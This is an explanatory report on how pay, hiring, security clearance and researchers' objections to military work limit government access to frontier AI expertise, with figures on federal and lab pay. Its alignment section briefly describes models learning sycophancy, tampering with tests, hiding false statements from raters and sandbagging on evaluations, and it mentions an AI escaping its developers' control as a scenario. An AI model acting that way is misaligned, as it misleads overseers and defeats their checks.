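# Technical talent gaps between governments and frontier AI labs, and their consequences for safety

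## What the talent gap is and why it might affect safety

The talent gap is the difference in number and skill between the AI experts a government can call on and those who work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments mostly don't build these models. Since 2024, however, a congressional commission and some researchers and commentators have proposed that a government, usually that of the United States, should build advanced AI itself or take charge of the companies that do. Such a programme would need people who can build the system and people who can tell whether it is safe, and most of both work in industry. Writers disagree about whether the shortage would make a programme more dangerous or mainly slower, and some would welcome a slower one.

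### Alignment expertise

A frontier lab builds a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, engineers run a very large computation that adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. In post-training, they train it further on examples, ratings and automatically scored tasks so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Alignment expertise is the ability to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend and to detect when it does not.

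Part of the skill lies in the training methods. Post-training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which can include bad behaviour. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training produces flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. If a programming task counts as solved once the tests pass, a model may learn to tamper with the tests, which is a form of reward hacking. Penalising a fault when it is seen may not remove it, because a model that loses points only for the false statements raters notice is under pressure to make ones they miss. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns a future US government project against hasty patches for this reason.

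Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and tendencies. This is difficult because some models can tell a test from ordinary use and may score below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators therefore have to work out whether a low score reflects inability. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, gives them a way to check without relying only on the model's answers.

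Someone must then judge whether the results can be trusted. Engineers in other dangerous industries write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Designers of American nuclear reactors, for example, must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then. If that is right, the most useful thing an expert can do may be to recognise that the evidence is too weak to justify going ahead.

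Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and which documents do not capture. A researcher who has watched many training runs learns which odd results are software bugs and which are real. She also remembers which fixes failed, and few people write those failures up.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. In testimony to Canada's parliament (reproduced on openparliament.ca), the AI researcher David Krueger described "a huge imbalance in terms of the talent". He attributed it partly to higher company salaries, and added that labs published most of their research until about five years ago but now release very little. Krueger, who wants stricter regulation of the companies, did not give a count of experts. A government can order a company to hand over documents about unpublished research, but it can get employees' tacit knowledge only if they join the government or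 cooperate while staying at the company.

### What governments do with advanced AI in late 2026

Governments test, buy and regulate advanced AI, but none leads its development. The main testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISSI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that began as the AI Safety Institute and was later called CAISI. Ministries and armed forces largely use models trained by companies.

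American policy in autumn 2026 followed this pattern. In late September, President Trump announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reported that he put Clayton in charge of a federal AI task force on 4 October. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the task force had 120 days to analyse the technology's risks and opportunities. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) found in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that it was focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. Supervising other people's models in this way requires far fewer experts than building one.

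### Calls for a state programme

The best-known call is for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. This is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report.

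The commissioners then recommended that Congress let the executive sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give goods in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority a US defence order can have. Neither step concerns alignment or hiring government experts. The commissioners seem to have assumed that the existing companies would supply the skill.

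Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. An essay in Lawfare responded to the commission by arguing that the Apollo programme was a better model than the wartime bomb project because it drew on more of society. *AGI and World Government*, from the research group Forethought, argued on certain assumptions that a coalition of democratic governments should oversee the first AGI project. The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that a technology this dangerous cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs.

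Adam Thierer, however, argued against government control or ownership of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it very unclear whether merging Western efforts would help, but tentatively concluded against it, chiefly because one project would concentrate too much power.

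### The forms a state programme could take

These proposals differ in what the government would control. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines a project as government-led if the government both decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model and acquires the finished model to use as it sees fit. Under this definition, officials need not choose the data or the technical settings, and a contractor may keep a copy.

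The test is strict. If the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but never got the model, the arrangement would fail the second condition. A law requiring companies to hand over certain models after training would fail the first. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important* describes a possible looser arrangement, in which officials informally follow a lab's progress long before anyone takes formal control.

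Anderson-Samways and Delaney divide the projects that pass into five forms, of which the participants in their forecasting workshop thought a consortium the likeliest.

| Form | How the project runs | Who employs the builders |
|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does all the work | The government, or a private firm that operates the laboratory |
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs, public or private, in one project | Companies, the government, or both |
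| Single contractor | One company accepts a contract and does all the work | The company |
| Nationalised company | The project begins in a private lab and ends in a government one | The company, then the government |
| Company compelled by law | The government forces one company to build the system | The company |

Some of the distinctions between categories are fine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory counts as a government laboratory because the Department of Energy owns it, although a private partner runs it. The Defense Production Act, a US law on industrial supply for national defence, lets the president make companies put government orders first. A company that signed a contract willingly remains a contractor even if the president later used this power to hurry the work. It counts as a compelled company only if the government forced it to accept the original contract.

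Under these definitions, nationalisation can mean taking over the whole company, the project team and its equipment, or just the weights of a half-finished model. Taking only the weights is the hardest case for safety, because the government would gain a powerful system at once without any of the people who knew its faults.

### Builders and deciding officials

A state programme could be short of experts among the builders, who train and test the system and look for faults, and among the officials who decide whether to continue, what the system may connect to and what to use it for. A contract with a frontier lab goes a long way towards solving the first shortage, because the lab's staff can do the work without leaving the lab. It doesn't address the second, because under the two-part test officials make the decisions in all five forms.

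Hastings-Woodhouse's design shows how skilled staff and an expert board depend on each other. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected extreme danger. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, with the final decision made by a board of technical experts. The board would also have to accept a safety case, by a supermajority, before each new stage. If the board could not follow the technical argument, it might reject a correct warning from staff, and even an expert board could not assess a fault that no one on the staff was skilled enough to find.

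The officials who lead on AI in Washington are mostly generalists in this sense. Besides Clayton, the members the Associated Press named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They can take advice, and the think tank IFP has urged Congress to give the Commerce Department's testing centre at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly.

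It is uncertain how far officials can rely on advice in place of their own understanding. In a forum thread on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one commenter guessed that fewer than 500 people, and possibly none, could check a technical argument that one family of AI systems was aligned and another was not. The reply was that few people can check any safety case and that the rest defer to a body such as AISI. That is reasonable as long as the advisers agree, but when they disagree, officials have to judge the matter themselves, or at least decide whom to believe.

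### The two rival claims

The first claim is that, at any given level of AI capability, a programme with less expertise is more likely to make a mistake that causes serious harm. Its builders may introduce a fault during training or miss one in testing, and its officials may overrule a sound warning. One commenter in the same thread, who works on alignment, thought a US project launched soon would be run by an appointee who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. That prediction is about particular politicians, but a lack of expertise could lead to the same kinds of mistakes in any programme.

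The second claim is that a less expert programme takes longer to reach each level of capability, so by any given date it has built less dangerous systems and left more time for research on controlling them. The closest published version is another comment in the thread, that centralisation "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress". Davidson thought this a reasonable argument for centralising but disagreed with it. He opposed bureaucracy that slows everything and lowers competence indiscriminately, because reducing the risk also takes competent people. The exchange was about bureaucracy, so the argument applies to a shortage of experts only if the shortage would slow a programme in the same way.

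Both claims can be true. Let *p* be the probability that a programme has built a system capable of catastrophe by a certain date, and *q* the probability that catastrophe follows if it has. The risk by that date is *p* × *q*. The first claim is that less expertise raises *q*, and the second is that it lowers *p*. To use invented numbers, an expert programme with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1 has a risk of 8%. An inexpert one with *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.3 has a risk of 12%, but if the shortage cuts *p* to 0.2, its risk is only 6%. For later dates, *p* may approach 1 for both programmes, and then the delay has a lasting benefit only if someone used it to lower *q*.

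The second claim also holds only if the shortage slows the programme more than other factors speed it up. Hadshar and Davidson note that pooling Western computing power could speed up the work even as bureaucracy and reduced innovation slowed it down, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats centralisation as something that could speed it up. Historical comparisons are hard to interpret. In the forum thread, one participant blamed the slow progress of nuclear fusion on centralised funding. Another replied that fusion had been waiting for better materials and magnets, and that its difficulty may have led to the centralisation.

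If a slow state programme replaces the companies, it will hold back all American frontier development but not China's. If the companies continue alongside it, the most capable systems will come from outside the programme. The talent shortage may also be worse in some fields than in others. The worst combination would be a programme that inherits a lab's weights and computers but few of its alignment researchers, because it could be nearly as fast as the lab but considerably less safe.

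No state programme has yet built a frontier system, so all the evidence is indirect. Pay and hiring records can show how large the gap is, and surveys can show how many researchers would refuse to help close it. Forecasts show what informed people expect, and mathematical models can identify which assumptions make each claim true. The best evidence on cause and effect comes from experiments on pay and competence in other public services, though the work there is very different. Past weapons programmes and current government AI bodies are closer to the subject, but there are few of them, and it is hard to separate the effect of expertise from other factors.

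## Records of pay, hiring and security clearance

### Government pay

The General Schedule (GS), a pay table with 15 grades and ten steps in each, sets the salaries of most professional employees of the US federal government. An experienced AI researcher would normally enter at GS-15, the top grade. IFP put the maximum salary for that grade in Washington at $195,200 in 2025. It rose to $197,200 in 2026, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. A recruit who starts at step 1 earns $169,279.

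The law caps General Schedule salaries at those of assistant secretaries. This ceiling takes effect at step 6, so the last four steps bring no raise. My Federal Retirement, a website for federal staff, lists the highest basic salary as $164,301, and Washington's location supplement of 33.94% would bring that to about $220,000. The ceiling therefore costs the longest-serving GS-15 employees up to $23,000 a year.

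Agencies have legal ways to pay more. The Senior Executive Service, the corps of top career managers, pays $151,661 to $228,000, according to the Federal Register (2026). Senior scientific posts have a similar pay range, and IFP suggests that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre use them for its senior researchers. Agencies can also use the excepted service, which covers posts outside the standard civil service rules. But most federal employees cannot earn more than a cabinet secretary, whose 2026 salary PolicyRisk lists as $253,100. At most, these routes add about $56,000 a year to the GS-15 ceiling.

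These tables don't cover employees of government contractors, including the private operators of some national laboratories. Federal rules limit how much of an employee's pay a company can charge to certain contracts, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers.

European governments pay no better. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs with packages of £65,000 to £145,000, but its most senior specialists would earn only about £69,000 without a special allowance for technical talent. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose models, has hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents, with basic pay of roughly €50,000 to €100,000 a year, excluding allowances. They pay the EU's own income tax, which is fairly low.

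### Lab pay and a four-year comparison

The best evidence on lab pay comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its costs when it prepared to go public in late 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month for the third quarter. The average includes sales and administrative staff, so researchers probably receive more. A few receive far more. Kabir mentions one who reportedly joined Meta for a package worth over $1 billion and left in September after a year.

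Most of this pay is in shares. 杨's *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the same filing, put the workforce at 5,300 and equity awards at $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion total. The other $600 million covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and the company's payroll taxes.

At Anthropic's average cost per employee, $106,920 a month, a researcher would cost the company about $5.13 million over the next four years. At a federal agency in Washington, a researcher starting at GS-15 step 1 would normally move up one step a year and earn $169,279, $174,922, $180,565 and $186,207, or about $711,000 in total. The Anthropic figure is about seven times as high. Both totals assume that 2026 rates stay the same, as My Federal Retirement expects General Schedule rates to do in 2027.

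| Where the researcher works | Four-year total |
|---|---|
| Federal agency, GS-15, starting at step 1 | $711,000 |
| Federal agency, GS-15, at the ceiling throughout | $789,000 |
| Federal agency, top of the senior executive range | $912,000 |
| Federal agency, at the general limit on federal pay | $1.01 million |
| Anthropic, average cost without equity | $1.81 million |
| Anthropic, average cost with equity | $5.13 million |

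The comparison overstates the pay gap in one respect, because Anthropic's figures include benefits and payroll taxes and the federal salaries do not. IFP estimates that a technical employee with a salary of $195,200 costs the government about $350,000 a year. That figure includes overheads as well as benefits, so it overstates what the employee receives, but Anthropic's average is still 3.7 times as high. The true ratio for an average employee is probably between four and seven.

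Equity also makes the lab's figure less certain than a salary. Companies generally record share awards at their value on the grant date, so an employee ends up with more than the recorded amount if the price rises and less if it falls. But even if the shares became worthless, the lab's average pay would still be more than twice the federal salary.

These sums matter most if the government directly employs the people who build the models. If it contracted with a frontier lab instead, they would keep their company pay, and the federal pay ceiling would affect only the officials who supervise them. A government laboratory could also match the labs' pay if Congress changed the law. Paying 300 researchers Anthropic's average would cost about $385 million a year. A testing body could not afford this, but a state programme that trained frontier models would spend far more on computers, so for such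 a programme the pay gap is mainly a legal obstacle.

### Hiring in ordinary times and in emergencies

In fiscal year 2023, the federal government took about 100 days on average to hire someone, from when a manager confirmed the need to the recruit's first day. In May 2025 the Trump administration set a target of under 80 days. Agencies ordinarily hire by competition, in which they advertise the job publicly, rank the applicants and give preference to military veterans. An agency with direct-hire authority can skip the ranking, and it can fill some posts in the excepted service without a competition.

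The most detailed study of these shortcuts is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in November 2025 and also available from the Institute for Law and AI. It examines how the government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks in an emergency, such as if criminals stole a frontier model or an AI system escaped its developers' control. The study drew on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and non-profits, and found that most of the relevant experts work outside government and that federal teams were capable but small and overstretched.

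They chose three hiring mechanisms as the most promising, and found serious gaps in each.

| Mechanism | Who can join | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Excludes companies and independent researchers; usually takes three to six months and sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including lab employees | The expert may not do the work of regular staff; pay stops at the basic GS-15 rate, about $163,000 in 2025 |
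| Schedule A appointment, for categories of post that OPM exempts from competition | Depends on the category, but often anyone | The government must pay the whole salary on the General Schedule; some appointments last only 30 to 60 days |

The loan scheme is in some ways the best of the three, because the home institution can keep paying some or all of the salary and the assignment can last up to four years. But the labs cannot take part, even those with a public mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal name as Anthropic, PBC, which stands for public benefit corporation. This is a kind of for-profit company that pursues a stated social purpose, and such companies are ineligible.

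An expert or consultant can also give up government pay and keep a lab salary. This avoids the pay ceiling, but conflict-of-interest rules bar federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. A lab researcher who owns shares in her employer could hardly advise on whether to halt its training run. Equity made up almost two thirds of Anthropic's compensation costs in the third quarter of 2026, so the rules affect the largest part of what such a researcher earns. She could sell the shares she already owns, but she normally loses her unvested shares if she resigns from the lab.

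An agency can also make this easier by designating someone who serves for only part of the year as a "special government employee", who faces milder conflict-of-interest rules, or by hiring that person's employer as a contractor. Contractors' staff do not face the same conflict rules as federal employees, and a contract drawn up in advance can keep experts on call, so a contract is probably the quickest way to get a whole team. But it also leaves the government relying on people whose employer may have a stake in their advice.

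The study concerns stints of days or months, and some of its reasoning does not apply to a state programme. According to the study, keeping hundreds of specialists permanently on competitive pay would be too expensive. That is true for most agencies, but much less so for one already spending billions on a model. The study's finding on speed still applies. A programme that took control of a half-finished model would immediately need people who understood it, and the ordinary hiring routes would take months to supply them.

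IFP describes a milder emergency that has already happened. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, both much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own, the White House hastily set up a task force. Weeks later, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos, a problem that more staff would not have solved. IFP also found that many questions from policymakers went unanswered because no one in government had the resources to work on them.

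### Clearance and citizenship

Recruits who will see classified material also need a security clearance. In late 2025, a Secret clearance typically took several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material took from six months to more than a year. Top Secret cases earlier that year averaged about eight months. Agencies can grant interim clearances during an investigation and can accept clearances issued by other agencies, though they don't always do so.

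The delay matters more for short appointments. If a recruit on a two-year term waits eight months for a Top Secret clearance, she spends a third of her service unable to see the most sensitive work. Starting the investigation before she arrives shortens the time she spends without access, but many people with other offers won't wait to start.

Officials decide each case under 13 guidelines, which include loyalty, foreign ties, debts, criminal conduct, drug use and the mishandling of protected information. A problem under one guideline does not necessarily mean a refusal, because officials are supposed to weigh the person's whole record. The guidelines on drug use and foreign influence probably matter more for AI researchers than for most applicants. Federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including cannabis, even in states that allow it. Officials use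 their judgement about past use, which may put off applicants from places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is relatively common. The guideline on foreign influence covers close relatives abroad, so it can count against a researcher who became an American citizen years ago but whose parents still live in China.

Citizenship is a much harder barrier. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, normally restricts clearances to US citizens, whether born in the country or naturalised. As an exception, an agency with a compelling need for a foreigner's special expertise can grant limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the United States could release to that person's own country, and only if investigators can check the person's previous ten years. This exception is practically useless for a Chinese researcher working on a secret American AI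 model. A separate rule normally keeps non-citizens out of competitive civil service jobs, even those that need no clearance.

The best-known figures on where researchers come from date from 2022, when the think tank MacroPolo studied authors whose papers were accepted that year by NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Of those working at American institutions, 37% had taken their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. The country of a first degree is a reasonable guide to where someone grew up, but it does not establish their current citizenship, which labs do not routinely publish for their staff.

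The rule would exclude researchers from abroad who have not become citizens. Nobody has published what fraction of AI researchers from abroad this is. Many are young, and naturalisation usually takes at least five years after permanent residence, for which Chinese and Indian applicants often wait a long time. If 63% of a lab's researchers came from abroad and between half and three quarters of them are still non-citizens, the rule would exclude roughly 32% to 47% of the research staff.

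The estimate could be too high, because conference authors include many foreign students who never join a lab. It could also be too low for particular companies, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. If an American programme absorbed it, much of its staff would be neither American citizens nor resident in the country. The rule would exclude far fewer people in sales, legal and administrative work, so the percentages don't apply to Anthropic's whole workforce of 5,300.

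The citizenship rule is a broader obstacle than the pay ceiling because it covers contractors as well as federal employees. A consortium of labs, which forecasters thought the most likely form for a state programme, could match its researchers' current pay and still lose a third or more of them when the government classified the work. The government could leave most alignment research unclassified so that foreigners could continue it. But they would have to study older or weaker models, leaving the smaller group with clearances to study faults that appear only in the newest system.

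British rules are somewhat more flexible. The UK's Security Check, roughly equivalent to a US Secret clearance, depends largely on how long someone has lived in the country, normally at least five years. Many civil service posts are also open to Irish and Commonwealth citizens. AISI can therefore consider some foreign researchers whom an American agency would have to turn away.

### Recruitment drives and the talent reserve

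The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made six recommendations for emergencies. It said agencies should list the AI security experts they already have and make more use of contracts negotiated in advance. Congress or OPM should create a way to hire quickly from companies, or Congress could open the loan scheme to companies. Agencies should speed up clearance and apply more consistent standards on past drug use. They should also train or hire recruiters who can tell a good AI specialist from a weak one, since many hiring managers lack the technical knowledge. The most ambitious recommendation was a national reserve corps of experts who would obtain clearances in advance, train together and keep their ordinary jobs until the government called on them. They would have pay and job protection like those of military reservists.

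President Trump took up the idea of a reserve on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the director of OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The director could have met that deadline without enrolling anyone. The memorandum set no target size against which to measure recruitment, and no pay or date for the first recruits. It also did not mention advance clearance or protection for members' jobs.

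The memorandum also directed agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff, and to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable. That research needs much the same people as alignment work at the labs, so the memorandum adds to the demand for them without raising any of the legal limits on what agencies can pay them.

The administration launched the larger recruitment effort, the US Tech Force, in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years, with a first-year class of 1,000. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that OPM had hired about 200 people by May 2026, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June, and on 17 November Kupor, the director of OPM, gave the number as "just about 500".

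This is half the target after eleven months, though most of the growth came in the last five. The May figures also show a large gap between the number of offers accepted and the number of people who had started work. Dawn Zimmer, the chief information officer at the Department of Energy, complained in June that onboarding took too long even when Tech Force had found the candidates. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's cloud-security programme, wrote in an August post that the preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. He was temporarily on administrative leave after the post. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the programme would reach its goal.

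The Pentagon has its own branch, War Force, which plans to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). Its recruits are also young and serve for two years (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). The emphasis on youth is now general policy. In August, OPM told agencies to aim for at least 33% early-career workers among their external hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

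Young engineers can do a lot for agencies that want to use commercial AI models, and they are cheaper to hire because they give up less to join. But a state programme would need people who have already trained frontier models and seen the training go wrong, and few people have done that early in their careers. Tech Force's 500 engineers are also spread over many agencies. Tech Force is better evidence of how fast the federal government can hire technologists in general than of whether it can hire alignment experts.

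### Good recruits on government pay

A common reply to these figures is that pay is not decisive. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, has noted that the British and American AI institutes recruited well despite government pay scales. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the American institute in 2024, and the British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People like this could have earned far more in industry, but some researchers already have enough money, and others want to influence policy or think that public testing is the most useful work they can do.

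Ball's point is a good argument against the claim that a government cannot recruit excellent people on a government salary, but it is less convincing as a prediction about a state programme, which would need many more of them. The first few dozen recruits are likely to be those who care most about public service or least about money, and the next few hundred may well want higher pay. A programme that built advanced AI for military purposes would also put off some people glad to work for a testing institute. Motivation also does not help a researcher who is ineligible for a clearance.

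Kupor told a graduating class of government technology fellows in July, "This government has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). He and Ball could both be right, since a few small teams can recruit well while most agencies lack talent.

Personnel records cannot show how good the recruits are. A GS-15 salary looks the same in the files whether the employee is one of the best evaluators in the world or someone no lab would hire. Low pay could attract committed people who turn down much better offers or people who have no such offers, and the average salary would be the same. Job titles also help little, because an "AI engineer" may fine-tune models or connect a chatbot to a benefits database.

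The records also leave out everyone who never applied. If a researcher sees the salary or citizenship requirement and decides not to apply, no agency records the loss. A full class of recruits therefore would not prove that the barriers were harmless, and a vacancy does not show which barrier was responsible. Data on recruits' previous employers, technical test results and length of stay would be more informative than headcounts. For a state programme, the most useful figure would be the number of staff who had already found a serious fault in a frontier model, but no pay table or hiring report includes it.

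## Surveys and public refusals: researchers' willingness to do military work

Some researchers who could get a clearance and would accept government pay would still turn down a state programme because they object to military work. Surveys from 2019 and 2020 suggest that these objections depend heavily on what the AI is for. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave researchers at several companies a reason to act on their objections, but far fewer resigned than the survey answers had suggested.

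### The surveys of 2019 and 2020

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. They emailed 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Each respondent considered two randomly assigned military uses of AI, out of three, and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on each one. Those who opposed the work also said what they would do if their own organisation took it on.

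| Use | Oppose | Support | Would avoid the project | Would resign or threaten to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 7% | 55% | 31% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 41% | 28% | 29% | 11% |
| Military logistics | 14% | 44% | 10% | 2% |

Each percentage is a share of the people who considered that use, who numbered between 281 and 306. Industry researchers opposed autonomous weapons as strongly as academics did and opposed surveillance somewhat more, so they are probably no easier to recruit than academics.

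A state programme to build AGI would not fit any of these categories, because one general model could plan supply routes, read intercepted messages and select targets. Researchers' willingness to join would depend largely on which use they had in mind, and on whether officials could credibly promise to rule out any of these uses.

The other survey comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses (4%). Of those who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Defense Department money, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative. CSET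 later noted that only 7% felt extremely negative. These respondents seem much friendlier to the military than the conference authors, but they were asked about defence projects in general, most of which are not autonomous weapons.

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five hypothetical contracts. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% (eight people) of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets for American soldiers. The contracts were assigned at random, so the task itself probably explains most of the difference. With so few respondents, however, the true figure for the headsets could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 64%. Respondents were also less willing to work on the Pentagon's back-office software than on disaster relief, so combat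 was not the only thing that put them off.

The response rate is a bigger worry than the small groups. Aiken and colleagues got about the same rate after removing references to national security from the invitation, which suggests that the topic was not what put people off. However, respondents trusted the US government more than Americans in general do, and may have been more open to defence work than colleagues who ignored the email.

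Respondents' willingness depended on the funder as well as the task. A majority said they would be more willing if the funding were only for basic research. Respondents had favourable views of the National Science Foundation and of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department that later housed the American AI Safety Institute. Most also viewed DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, favourably. They gave the Department of Homeland Security the lowest rating.

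Zhang and colleagues asked people how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73 and the US government 1.11. OpenAI scored 1.59, and international research bodies such as CERN scored 1.96. The American public gave the US military 1.56, so a military programme that the public trusted could still deter the researchers it needed to hire.

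Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and researchers may think differently now. The most relevant recent data are about the public and come from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries conducted in January 2026. Support for military AI fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The public, at least, still draws much the same distinctions between tasks as researchers did in 2019.

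### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and gave Google an 18-month contract. The following year about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers made up nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people that Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed that spring. Google decided not to renew the contract and said it would not support the use of AI in weapons. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues a year later, 59% of researchers supported Google's withdrawal and 9% opposed it.

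A similar protest at Microsoft failed. Some employees asked the company to withdraw its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but Microsoft refused and won the contract in October 2019. According to The Next Web (2026), the Maven protest succeeded because Google could easily give up a few million dollars. That explanation also fits the Microsoft case, as JEDI was worth up to $10 billion. Officials running a state programme would lose far more than Google did by giving in to a petition.

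Staff at Google DeepMind also had reason to expect restraint because the lab and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher, signed it too. In May 2024, 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts. *Deep conflict at DeepMind* (Nover, 2024) describes the letter, which TIME first reported. Google later removed the ban on weapons work from its AI principles.

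### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. The company refused to drop its conditions that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans (Change Research, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products within six months.

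Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the government's action retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). The ruling did not bring the work back, and Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reported in September that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted that on 1 May the Pentagon had named eight of Anthropic's replacements, including Google, in agreements on AI for classified networks.

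A government can evidently replace a lab that refuses its terms if rivals have comparable models, but it does not get the first lab's researchers or their tacit knowledge. It could also try to compel the company. Google and OpenAI staff said in an open letter that the Pentagon had considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Even if the government compelled a company, it would still depend on the staff staying in their jobs.

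By 28 February, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed that letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March and reported that employees of both companies had also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Dean (The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*). The signatories of both letters asked for the same two limits as Anthropic had, so they could still have been willing to do other military work.

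A later letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further and asked Google to reject all classified work. Its roughly 600 signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. A state programme would probably be classified from the start, so anyone who held to the letter's position would have to refuse to join, even if the programme never built a weapon.

Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon in April anyway. The agreement allowed the government to use Gemini models for any lawful purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). In May, DeepMind's British staff began a campaign to form a union (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). One of the lab's engineers told Bloomberg that Google's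 management encouraged employees to trust the company's leaders.

### Resignations and signatures as a share of staff

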